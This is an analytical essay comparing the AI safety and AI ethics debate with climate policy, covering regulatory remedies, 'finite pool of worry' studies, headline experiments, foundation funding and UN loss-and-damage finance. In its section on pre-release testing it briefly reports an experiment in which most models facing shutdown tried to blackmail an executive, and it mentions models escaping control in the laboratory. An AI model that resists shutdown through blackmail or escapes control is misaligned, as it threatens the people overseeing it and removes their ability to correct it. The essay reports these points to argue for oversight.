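Climate scientists can point to "thermometers, satellites and ice cores" (Chatonsky, *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, 2026). Chatonsky, who invests in AI companies, thinks loss of control over AI could be worse than climate change, but concedes that its probability is more uncertain and that people dispute how it would happen. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, calls this gap in understanding the most striking difference between the fields. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, points out that climate scientists took years to build a consensus that reassured policymakers. AI safety researchers haven't built one yet and may not have the time.

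Lovely cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine learning researchers saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Most of the others presumably thought the chance was smaller. Climate scientists aren't divided like that over whether the planet will keep warming.

An energy researcher argues in Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* that governments needn't wait for agreement. The economist Martin Weitzman reasoned in 2014 that the worst outcomes of climate change, even if unlikely, were uncertain and bad enough to justify strong policies. The researcher applies the same reasoning to AI. Like Price's argument about aviation, this should persuade someone who thinks the danger is small but real, though it won't persuade someone who agrees with Whittaker that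 the danger is a ghost story.

Some climate campaigners have been persuaded that the danger from AI is real. Bill McKibben, one of the best known, signed the 2023 extinction statement and gave the world's failure to heed early climate warnings as a reason, according to Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, which attacks him for it. An essay on illuminem, a website about sustainability, also takes the danger seriously enough to call for international safeguards against superintelligence, but it still objects that panic about superintelligence leads people to underestimate the acute harms of AI. Its author thinks warnings that superintelligence is near are probably exaggerated. Grunewald's view that the two sides disagree about whether the danger is real therefore explains much of the quarrel, but not all of it.

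Timing weakens the comparison further. Häggström wants people to stop calling AI safety "long-term", because many forecasts of when AI could escape human control have shortened from decades to less than ten years. The Resources essay puts the greatest climate risks decades or centuries away and the worst AI scenarios several years away. If these timelines are right, AI safety researchers are no longer comparable to scientists who model the distant future. They have a stronger claim to attention now, and are more likely to compete with AI ethics researchers for legislators' time over the same few years.

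### Who raises the alarm

Swoboda and colleagues note that energy companies used their influence to play down the risks of their products. Climate scientists therefore never had to explain why the heads of the largest oil companies were signing their warnings. AI safety researchers do have to explain why the heads of AI companies sign theirs, and those signatures make critics suspicious. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which works on AI's present harms, told Lovely that she sees talk of existential risk as "a play to take all the air out of the room". Chatonsky instead treats warnings from the people building AI as "a signal worth weighting heavily".

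Companies' responses to proposed laws are more informative than their warnings. Lovely reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was influential in an unsuccessful effort to keep models like the one behind ChatGPT out of the European Union's AI Act. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a veteran campaigner describes AI companies cutting safety funding and opposing any serious regulation, and sees the same alliance of corporations and governments as in the struggle over climate change. By contrast, the Resources essay says the companies have pushed for federal rules for years, partly because their investors' returns depend on it.

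Both accounts can be true, since a company may ask for regulation in general while fighting a bill that would bind it. Dahlgren mentions that AI now has its own form of greenwashing, or advertising environmental virtues that a company doesn't have. AI companies therefore lobby more like oil companies than their public statements suggest.

Brauner and Chan pointed out in TIME that most signatories of the extinction statement were academics outside industry. Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, told Lovely that fear of extinction is "a very anti-industry belief to have", because a company building something that could kill everyone should face very strict laws.

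### Four remedies

*Pre-release testing* would let a regulator hold back a model until it had passed tests for both bias and loss of control. The Resources essay reports that the White House might begin reviewing models before release, and argues that a law passed by Congress could be more transparent and consistent. The two camps could share such a law, but they would need different tests. A test for bias compares how a system treats different groups of people in a task such as sorting job applications. A test for loss of control has to catch behaviour that a model may try to hide. Chatonsky describes an Anthropic experiment from 2025 in which 16 models had access to a simulated company's emails and faced shutdown. Most tried to blackmail the executive making the decision, which tests of hiring software would not have revealed.

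A rule about release also protects people from some dangers better than others. Biased software harms nobody until someone uses it, but a model that can escape might do so in the laboratory, before release. Legislators would have to keep the tests up to date, too. Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons* (2025) describes how governments began to regulate deepfakes in 2019, years after deepfake pornography appeared, with rules too rigid to cover new uses of the technology.

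*Liability* works well for ordinary harms. If Porcha Woodruff can win damages for a false arrest, the police and their suppliers have a reason to prevent the next one. It works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases a system with a 1 in 100 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

$10 trillion × 0.01 = $100 billion,

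but the most the company can pay is $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only

$100 billion × 0.01 = $1 billion.

The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it a hundredth of the incentive it should have, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Duties that apply before any damage occurs avoid this problem. illuminem's *How private tech companies are capturing constitutional power while regulators sleep* proposes borrowing such duties from climate litigation, including due diligence and the duty to prevent cross-border harm.

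*Disclosure* comes closer to serving both sides. Outsiders who know what data a company used can look for prejudice in it, and a regulator who sees the company's test results and accident reports can look for signs of either kind of danger. The two camps are likely to disagree about publishing the model itself, because anyone who downloads it can try to remove the safeguards. Richards and colleagues describe this conflict. A company could show the model to a regulator and approved researchers without publishing it, though critics who distrust both companies and governments may not think that's enough.

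*Slower release* is the closest equivalent to closing the coal plant, because it postpones every harm a new system might do, including harms nobody has thought to test for. In one respect it should be easier than cutting emissions. *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that billions of people emit carbon dioxide but only a handful of laboratories build the most advanced AI. It also argues that the case for restraint is much harder to make in AI, because nobody ever claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. A delay does nothing about systems already in use, such as the software that misidentified Woodruff. It may also do little to prevent a loss of control if companies keep training stronger models and using them internally.

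Slower release would need public support, and warning about extinction may not be the best way to win it. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people were worried about losing jobs and 27% about AI going rogue, the lowest figure of all. Safety advocates used to fear that taking up everyday concerns such as jobs would push extinction out of legislation, which is the displacement claim in reverse. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, these concerns may instead get extinction onto the agenda. Wiblin made much the same case for campaigning against soot. But a government could respond to fears about jobs with wage insurance or a basic income, two options in the Resources essay, without slowing AI companies, just as a power company can filter out soot and keep burning coal.

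## Surveys and experiments on whether one worry displaces another

Some AI safety advocates used to fear that concern about jobs would push extinction off the agenda, and many AI ethics researchers fear the reverse. Both fears assume that people have a limited amount of concern, an idea psychologists call the "finite pool of worry". They have often tested it on climate change, by asking whether a recession, a pandemic or a war makes people care less about warming. More recently, a few researchers have asked a similar question about AI.

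### A limited capacity for worry

In 1991 Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer reported that when people worry more about one risk, they tend to worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber used this idea to explain why public concern about the environment rises and falls, writing in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) that it is "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". She thinks this matters because worry motivates people to protect themselves more than any calculation of the odds does. If people worry less about a risk, they may take fewer precautions, even though the danger hasn't changed.

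Her main evidence was an experiment with farmers in Argentina. They made the same crop decisions in two imagined seasons and rated four worries from 0 to 10: politics, weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices. For the second season, the experimenters added a forecast of bad weather. The farmers' worry about climate went up, as expected, and their worry about politics went down, although nothing about Argentine politics had changed. Within each season, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate, with correlations of about −0.5.

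The farmers' worry about politics fell as another worry rose, but perhaps only briefly. They had just read a forecast, and politics may have seemed less relevant to the decision they faced. By the next election, they could have been as worried about politics as before.

Weber warned climate scientists and policymakers that frightening people about warming might weaken concern about other dangers, so she advised them to decide which set of risks they wanted the public to keep in mind. Critics make much the same argument about warnings of extinction from AI.

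### Climate concern during the pandemic

If worry is finite, COVID-19 should have left people with less of it for climate change. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*. They had surveyed 2,777 people in the UK in April 2019, and 1,858 of them answered the same questions again in June 2020, three months into lockdown.

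Respondents' views on climate change had hardly changed. On three of the four questions about how serious it is, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents had become very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it. In the second survey, 55% thought climate change was the bigger threat to the future of the world, and 33% chose COVID-19. For the UK, the split was almost even, with 42% choosing climate change and 43% COVID-19.

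The topics people discussed changed much more. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% between March and August. Even the highest monthly share in the pandemic period (0.085%) was below the lowest in the year before (0.104%). The drop wasn't simply due to extra tweets about the pandemic. About 1.5% of tweets contained "covid", and adding that many would have lowered the climate share only from 0.145% to 0.143%. Tweets with other pandemic words would have lowered it further, but they would have had to make up half of all tweets to explain the whole drop.

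So people can stop talking about climate change even if they are as concerned about it as ever. This matters for the displacement claim because politicians and editors respond partly to what people talk about, so an issue can lose its place in public debate without anyone deciding that it has become less serious.

The survey can't fully isolate the effect of the pandemic. School strikes, Extinction Rebellion's protests and the Australian wildfires happened between the two surveys, and they might have raised concern about climate change that COVID-19 then lowered. Evensen and colleagues think this unlikely, because only 3% of their sample said that they or a relative had joined the Extinction Rebellion protests, and hearing about such events wasn't associated with any significant change in how serious people thought climate change was. A bigger problem is that the questions measured people's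 beliefs rather than their anxiety, which is closer to what most of us mean by worry.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people thought and worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. The researchers, who included Weber herself, concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention but found "limited evidence" for a finite pool of worry.

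An earlier poster from the same project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), used about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When individuals became more worried about COVID-19, their worry about climate change tended to rise as well. In the news, though, more coverage of COVID-19 went with less coverage of climate change and terrorism, and with more coverage of unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic was damaging.

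Facebook users behaved similarly. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) analysed every link that Americans shared on the site between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80% in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly in the autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, then fell again.

Some evidence suggests that worry fell too. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Stony Brook University analysed nearly 24 million climate tweets from 2018 to 2022. In *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), they report that the tweets expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, even after accounting for news coverage, natural disasters and the 2020 election. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. But the average tweet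 may have become calmer without anyone worrying less, if the most anxious people stopped tweeting about the climate and left the subject to scientists and officials. Surveys that follow the same people over time, as Evensen and colleagues' did, avoid this problem.

Steady concern doesn't guarantee action either, because people can worry about many problems at once while a government has to decide which to deal with first. *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (2026) brings together polls in which roughly 60% of Americans say they worry about global warming, but only about 35% call it a top national priority, compared with about 75% for the economy.

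### Ukraine and Iran

War should be an even harder test than a pandemic. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) used a telephone survey of 2,014 adults in Ukraine from autumn 2023, about 19 months after Russia's full-scale invasion. Respondents rated how much the war had changed their lives from 0 to 10, and just over half chose 10. After adjustment for age, sex and region, the odds of being highly worried rather than unworried about climate-related weather were 2.35 times as high for those who chose 10 as for those who answered 5 or less.

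About 56% of the worst affected were highly worried, compared with 44% of the least affected, a smaller difference than the odds ratio can suggest. People who answered between 6 and 9 didn't differ significantly from the least affected.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that a severe crisis makes people more alert to other ways the systems they depend on could fail. A simpler explanation is that some people worry more about everything. Ogunbode, Player and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, describe an earlier survey of 539 young British adults in which those who often worried about climate change also tended to worry often about the economy, politics and their relationships. Ukrainians who are generally anxious might well report high levels of worry about both the war and climate change. Błaszczyk and Dyczek have no survey data from before the invasion, so they can't tell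 whether the war changed anyone's views. They also note that some respondents may have been thinking of environmental damage from the war itself.

Experimenters can avoid the problem of anxious people by randomly assigning what people read. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite two such experiments with different results. In one, Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policy less than those who read only about the climate. In the other, Germans were just as willing to support climate action when the experimenters mentioned the war. The first result is hard to interpret because the climate messages might have raised support without the other messages lowering it.

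The newest test, *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?* (Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2026), tracked 645.5 million reposts on Bluesky between September 2025 and August 2026, before and after the war on Iran began on 28 February. Nearly half of the users whose reposts about wars had mostly concerned Ukraine switched to reposting mostly about Iran. Users who had focused on Israel and the Palestinians were more likely to add the new war to their existing interest.

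Across all users, the share of reposts about Iran rose by 2.2 percentage points and the share about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict rose by 0.3, while the share about other political subjects fell by 3.9. That fall was larger than the two increases combined, so something else must also have drawn people away from politics. By the summer, most of the increase in Iran's share had disappeared.

If people treat AI the same way, those who read about extinction may also start paying attention to bias and surveillance, and subjects unconnected with AI will get less attention. Richards and colleagues argued that attention is finite and listed climate change, nuclear war and pandemics among the subjects likely to lose it. The Bluesky data fit that part of their argument better than the part about AI's present harms. But the two conflicts that gained attention together both involve Israel, so news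 about one is often news about the other, while extinction and biased hiring software have much less in common.

### Three experiments with headlines about AI

In November 2026, critics of extinction warnings were still claiming that these warnings distract from present harms. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argued that stories of catastrophe obscure strained power grids, exploited workers and invasive surveillance. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, had already tested whether such stories make the public less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the first half of 2024, and published their hypotheses in advance.

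Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

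Participants then rated the risks and benefits of AI. The questions fell under three headings:

- *Capability* was how likely people thought it was that AI will cause a problem or be capable of causing it.
- *Likelihood* was how likely they thought the problem was to occur within ten years.
- *Impact* was how significant they thought it would be if it did occur.

In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans the capability question. They then decided that this question might mix likelihood with impact, so in Study 2 they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about those separately. In Study 3 they asked 4,800 Americans about capability, likelihood and impact.

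The extinction headlines made people more afraid of extinction. Ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The displacement claim predicts that ratings of immediate harms should have gone down. This is what happened to them:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
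| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With that many tests, a few will pass by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upward.

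Six of the seven effects are increases, though only the first is statistically convincing. The one decrease was 0.42, in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, as the critics would predict. This result was clearly significant before the adjustment and only just missed the threshold after it, which is a poor reason to dismiss the finding.

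Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt, because it had more participants and found a rise of 0.11. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. That range excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but not a small one. However, Study 3 differed from Study 2 in that its participants were all American and rated every statement about immediate harms, rather than one chosen at random. If extinction headlines lowered concern only among British readers, Study 3 couldn't have detected it.

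In Study 3, participants also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

The title of Hoes and Gilardi's article is too strong for what they tested. They measured concern, but the pandemic studies suggest that attention is more limited than concern. Their participants read five headlines on one occasion, while critics object to years of coverage. An editor who runs a story about extinction may leave out one about wrongful arrests, and readers can't become concerned about arrests they never hear about. To measure that effect, a study should compare people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms, rather than with people who read nothing.

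### Searches, followers and grants

Grunewald looked at what people searched for and what foundations funded in 2023, before and after that spring's warnings about AI. He places himself closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp.

Google searches for most of the AI ethics researchers and organisations Grunewald checked stayed about level or rose after the warnings. Because interest in AI of every kind was growing, he also estimated how searches for 14 names and subjects moved with searches for existential risk, after allowing for searches about AI in general. He couldn't distinguish ten of the 14 effects from zero. Searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, went up with searches for existential risk. Searches for copyright and "AI ethics" went down as those for existential risk went up, though the effect for "AI ethics" was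 very small.

Perhaps the dispute made some critics better known while drawing people away from the subjects they write about. This could also be chance, since the model is so simple and found so few effects. Grunewald calls the evidence weak because his model assumes that nothing else moved several kinds of search up or down together, which the release of a new AI system could easily do.

AI ethics advocates also gained Twitter followers at least as quickly after the warnings as before. Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan each gained many around that time. But some of these new followers may have wanted to read arguments about extinction, so follower counts are weak evidence of interest in present harms.

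The grants are more informative, because the critics fear losing funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November ten American philanthropies announced they would put more than $200 million into work on present harms.

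These figures make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, and Grunewald claims little more than that. His table covers only two foundations and three recipients. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have begun considering the August grants before the warnings attracted much attention.

### Which messages move people to act

Extinction can't draw much public attention away from other subjects if it gets little itself. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and Britain's AI summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. A present harm seems to have made people curious about regulation after warnings of extinction had not.

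In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. Inequality also did badly, which is a problem for AI ethics researchers because their main concern is how unequally AI's harms fall.

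Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a policy institute. They believe that AI could cause human extinction, and they recommend campaigning on jobs and children to win support for rules that would also reduce that danger. The results favour this strategy, but not the extinction warning that they say persuaded them.

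Trippenbach and colleagues call existential-risk messages "ineffective" with the general public, but their method can't show that. Respondents had to pick a least compelling message every time, even if all four had persuaded them. Testing whether a message works at all would have required a comparison group that didn't see it. The researchers also didn't check whether reading about extinction made people care less about jobs, so the test can show which message is more persuasive but not whether one worry displaces another.

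### Funders, legislatures and newsrooms

The critics' main complaint is about institutions, but most of the experiments and surveys are about the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 overview of research on how people humanise AI, draws this distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open whether the warnings affect funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

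Public opinion may be an especially poor guide to what governments do about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. In a June 2025 survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health. A few hundred legislators, donors and editors could therefore shift their attention from bias to extinction without public opinion changing, and an experiment on the public would not detect that shift.

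Institutions also face firmer limits than individuals do, because a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. But what a grant for extinction research displaces depends on what the donor would have funded otherwise. If the donor would have bought malaria nets, the grant takes nothing from AI ethics, but if the money comes from a foundation's fixed budget for AI, it probably does. Researchers could look for displacement by comparing how much foundations gave to work on present harms before and after they took up existential risk with what similar foundations that didn't take it up gave over the same period. Grunewald's figures come from only two foundations, and he didn't make that comparison.

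Newsrooms are easier to study because researchers can count the stories they publish. A researcher could adapt Sisco and colleagues' analysis of news coverage during the pandemic to check whether newspapers carry fewer stories about wrongful arrests or chatbots in weeks when extinction is in the news. The researcher would have to allow for events such as the release of a powerful new AI model, which might produce stories of both kinds and hide any competition between them.

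Legislatures are the hardest case, because each passes too few AI laws for a count of this kind. The agenda of Britain's 2023 summit helps a little. Three of its four roundtables on risk were on subjects related to existential risk, and one was on democracy, rights and fairness. Grunewald accepts this as some evidence of displacement. The organisers had said in advance that existing international and national processes were better suited to problems such as bias. Testing that defence would require finding out whether those processes did more about bias after the summit than before.

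Legislators might also neglect present harms while still caring about them. Weber describes how people who take one step against a danger often stop there, because having done something relieves their worry. She found that American farmers who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s would change how they farmed, change how they priced their crops, or support government action, but rarely did more than one of these. Legislators who had passed a law against catastrophic risks might likewise feel that they had dealt with AI. The reverse could also happen, with a law on deepfakes making them less inclined to pass one on losing control of AI.

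## Cutting emissions, adapting and paying for losses in the UN climate talks

For years, many environmentalists feared that governments would lose interest in preventing a warmer world if they prepared for one. They wanted *mitigation*, or cuts in emissions. Poor countries also wanted help with *adaptation*, adjustments such as sea walls, hardier crops and flood warnings. Small island states asked who would pay for *loss and damage*, the harm that neither mitigation nor adaptation prevents. Climate negotiators have spent more than three decades on how to prevent a catastrophe without neglecting people who already need help, a problem that AI policymakers have faced only recently.

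### Why adaptation looked like surrender

As a US senator in 1992, Al Gore called adaptation a "kind of laziness" in his book *Earth in the Balance*. He thought it showed "an arrogant faith" that people could react in time to save themselves. Many environmentalists agreed. Roger Pielke Jr., in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, quotes The Economist's summary of their view that adapting was like putting out a fire on the Titanic, worth doing but less important than changing course.

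Their fear was reasonable. Building a sea wall doesn't require burning less coal, so a politician who opposed emission cuts could build one and claim to be dealing with climate change. This was the displacement claim in reverse, because the people who feared the worst were the ones complaining.

The political scientist Pielke (2005), in *Misdefining ‘‘climate change’’*, argued that the 1992 UN climate convention added to the prejudice against adaptation by defining climate change as the change that humans cause on top of natural variation. If the only benefit that counts is protection from man-made change, adaptation looks like an expense that people could have avoided by cutting emissions. But a flood barrier also stops floods that would have happened anyway, and a government that ignores those floods will undervalue the barrier.

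Two years later, Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007), in *Climate change 2007*, a commentary in Nature, called for an end to the "taboo on adaptation". They argued that emission cuts take decades to affect the climate, that people are becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to greenhouse gases, such as the growth of coastal cities, and that the people at greatest risk were demanding help. In the Philippines, politicians had begun to worry about a sea-level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year while ignoring the pumping of groundwater, which was making the land sink by several centimetres a year or more. Cutting emissions would not slow this sinking, which was the larger cause of flooding.

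The example also makes it harder to say who owes what, because rich countries caused much of the sea-level rise but didn't pump the groundwater.

Gore eventually told The Economist that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention" but had changed his mind, because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. Few specialists now treat adaptation as a substitute for mitigation. A 2025 commentary from LSE calls strong cuts in emissions "indispensable for keeping adaptation feasible". For example, a town can raise its sea wall to cope with half a metre of sea-level rise, but it would have to move if the water rose far enough.

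### Experiments on adaptation and support for cutting emissions

If Gore's first view was right, people who learn about adaptation should become less willing to cut emissions. Howell, Capstick and Whitmarsh (2016) tested this in *Impacts of adaptation and responsibility framings on attitudes towards climate change mitigation*. They randomly assigned 800 people in the UK to read one of four texts, which described either adaptation or mitigation by either individuals or the government. Overall, the text people read made no significant difference to their attitudes towards mitigation.

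An experiment with about 400 readers on each side can miss a small effect. Its margin of error is roughly 0.14 standard deviations, which on a five-point question would usually be between a tenth and a fifth of a point, too little to matter much in politics.

Other experiments count against the fear that learning about adaptation lowers support for mitigation. Carrico and colleagues (2015) found no evidence of this in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*. Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014) reported the opposite in New Zealand, in *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*. A likely explanation is that planning for a flood in your own town makes climate change seem more real.

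Howell and colleagues compared two messages that might compete with each other, which Hoes and Gilardi did not do in their AI experiments. But both teams measured only the opinions of people who had just read a short text, whereas negotiators had to divide a budget between wind farms and sea walls.

### From an insurance pool to a fund

In 1991, while governments were drafting the climate convention, Vanuatu proposed an international insurance pool on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States. Industrialised countries would fund the pool, which would compensate islands and low-lying countries for losses from rising seas. Vanuatu adapted the idea from a 1963 treaty on nuclear accidents, which bases each country's contribution partly on its national income and partly on the capacity of its reactors. In the islands' version, half of each country's contribution would depend on its income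 and half on its carbon dioxide emissions, so the formula took account of both ability to pay and responsibility.

The final convention did not include the pool. Loss and damage had no dedicated body until 2013, when countries set up the Warsaw International Mechanism, which mainly gathers knowledge and has no money to give to victims. Countries then built the Santiago Network, which arranges technical help, between 2019 and 2023, and agreed on a fund between 2021 and 2023 (Hong, 2026, *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*).

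Governments reached the decisive compromise in Paris in 2015. The Paris Agreement gave adaptation and loss and damage separate articles, Articles 7 and 8. Rich countries, above all the United States, would accept Article 8 only if it did not make them liable, so the accompanying decision states that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Several Pacific states, including Nauru and Tuvalu, formally declared that by joining they gave up none of their rights under international law.

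At the 2022 conference in Egypt, countries finally agreed to create the fund. They launched it a year later, with the World Bank as its host. Contributions are voluntary, so a country can pay without admitting that it owes anything.

Vanuatu continued to pursue liability by leading a campaign for an opinion from the International Court of Justice. In July 2025 the court advised that a state that breaches its climate obligations may have to compensate the states it injures. The opinion isn't binding, and a claimant would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the damage.

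Countries reached the Paris compromise without agreeing on whether cutting emissions or adapting mattered more. A Tuvaluan delegate who wanted help for the islands first could sign, as could a European who thought only emission cuts could save anyone, because each aim had its own article and its own officials to report on it. The agreement states that finance "should aim to achieve a balance between adaptation and mitigation", but it does not put a number on that balance.

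Loss and damage is hard to drop quietly because it has a separate legal standing. It now comes up at every annual conference, and a country that wants to ignore it has to argue against it in front of those it would leave without help. This partly answers the ranking and displacement claims, but it does less to answer the distribution claim. Although the rules distinguish developed from developing countries, the sentence on liability separates the payments from any wrongdoing by the countries that pay, and that wrongdoing is what many climate justice writers most want to establish.

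### How much money followed

The latest official estimate, from the UN Environment Programme, is that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035 (Global Issues, *‘The world is not ready’*, 2026). In 2024 they received between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in international public finance for adaptation, about a tenth of the estimated need. In 2025 countries called for this finance to triple by 2035, which would bring it to between $85 billion and $120 billion.

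The agency calculates that tripling would cover only 20–29% of the need. That looks wrong at first, since $120 billion is 39% of $305 billion. But Reuters' *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says* (2026) gives a second figure for the need in 2035, $420 billion, and

$120 billion ÷ $420 billion ≈ 29%,

so the larger figure evidently allows for inflation.

Rich countries provided or mobilised a record total of $136.7 billion in climate finance for poorer ones in 2024, according to *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* (Thwaites, 2026). Adaptation finance was far from an even share, equal to between a fifth and a quarter of that total, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same funds.

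The prospects are worse, because most donors' multi-year pledges ran out in 2025 and only five countries have made new ones. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, calculates that public pledges for the next few years come to $11.7 billion a year, down from about $40 billion. The United States has withdrawn from international climate efforts, and Germany, France and Japan haven't announced new plans. These pledges cover both mitigation and adaptation, and donors are cutting the total, not just moving money from one to the other.

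The loss and damage fund has much less:

| Purpose | Money so far | Need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptation in developing countries | $28.2–31.7 billion in 2024 | $305 billion a year by 2035 |
| Loss and damage fund | over $820 million pledged in total | $2.8 billion in requests already received |
| Nepal's recovery from the 2026 floods | about $20 million set aside by the fund | $4.7 billion |

Pledges to the loss and damage fund have hardly grown. They stood at $786 million in April 2025, according to Climate Funds Update's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. Whalesbook's *UN Climate Fund Faces Billions Shortfall Amid $400 Billion Annual Needs* puts them at about $822 million in March 2026, of which contributors had paid $448 million. More than 200 organisations have warned that the fund could run out of money by 2027, the earliest year its first formal round of new fundraising could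 start. Schalatek (2026), in *Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage*, fears that even with good rules it could remain "a largely empty shell". In July 2026, ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026) said the fund had still "not disbursed a single cent to affected communities" and largely blamed the World Bank's procedures.

Its first real test came a few weeks later, when a mountainside collapsed in the Himalayas on 26 August and sent a flood through parts of Nepal and China, killing more than 1,400 people. The research group World Weather Attribution found that warming had weakened the ice and frozen ground that helped hold the rock in place. Nepal's ministers wrote to the fund five days after the flood. The fund's board set aside about $20 million on 22 October, eight weeks after the flood. In Arasu (2026), *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery*, an official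 from Nepal's environment ministry calls this "a very small amount compared to what we lost".

The money from the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD), which countries created for disasters like this, would cover 0.4% of what Nepal needs to rebuild, and Nepal doesn't have it yet. Fill The Fund's *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), a campaigners' press release, explains that Nepal must first submit a proposal for the board to approve. According to the campaign's convenor, Harjeet Singh, developed countries on the board insisted that the decision must not set a precedent. By the end of September, Nepal had already received about $102 million from other donors at home and abroad, five times the amount from the FRLD.

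Before 2022, however, Nepal would have had no such fund to ask. The prime minister, Balendra Shah, told the United Nations that his country was paying "a colossal price" for a crisis it did not create. With the fund in place, his ministers could also submit a formal request, and board members from poor countries could force a meeting about it.

### What countries decided in Antalya

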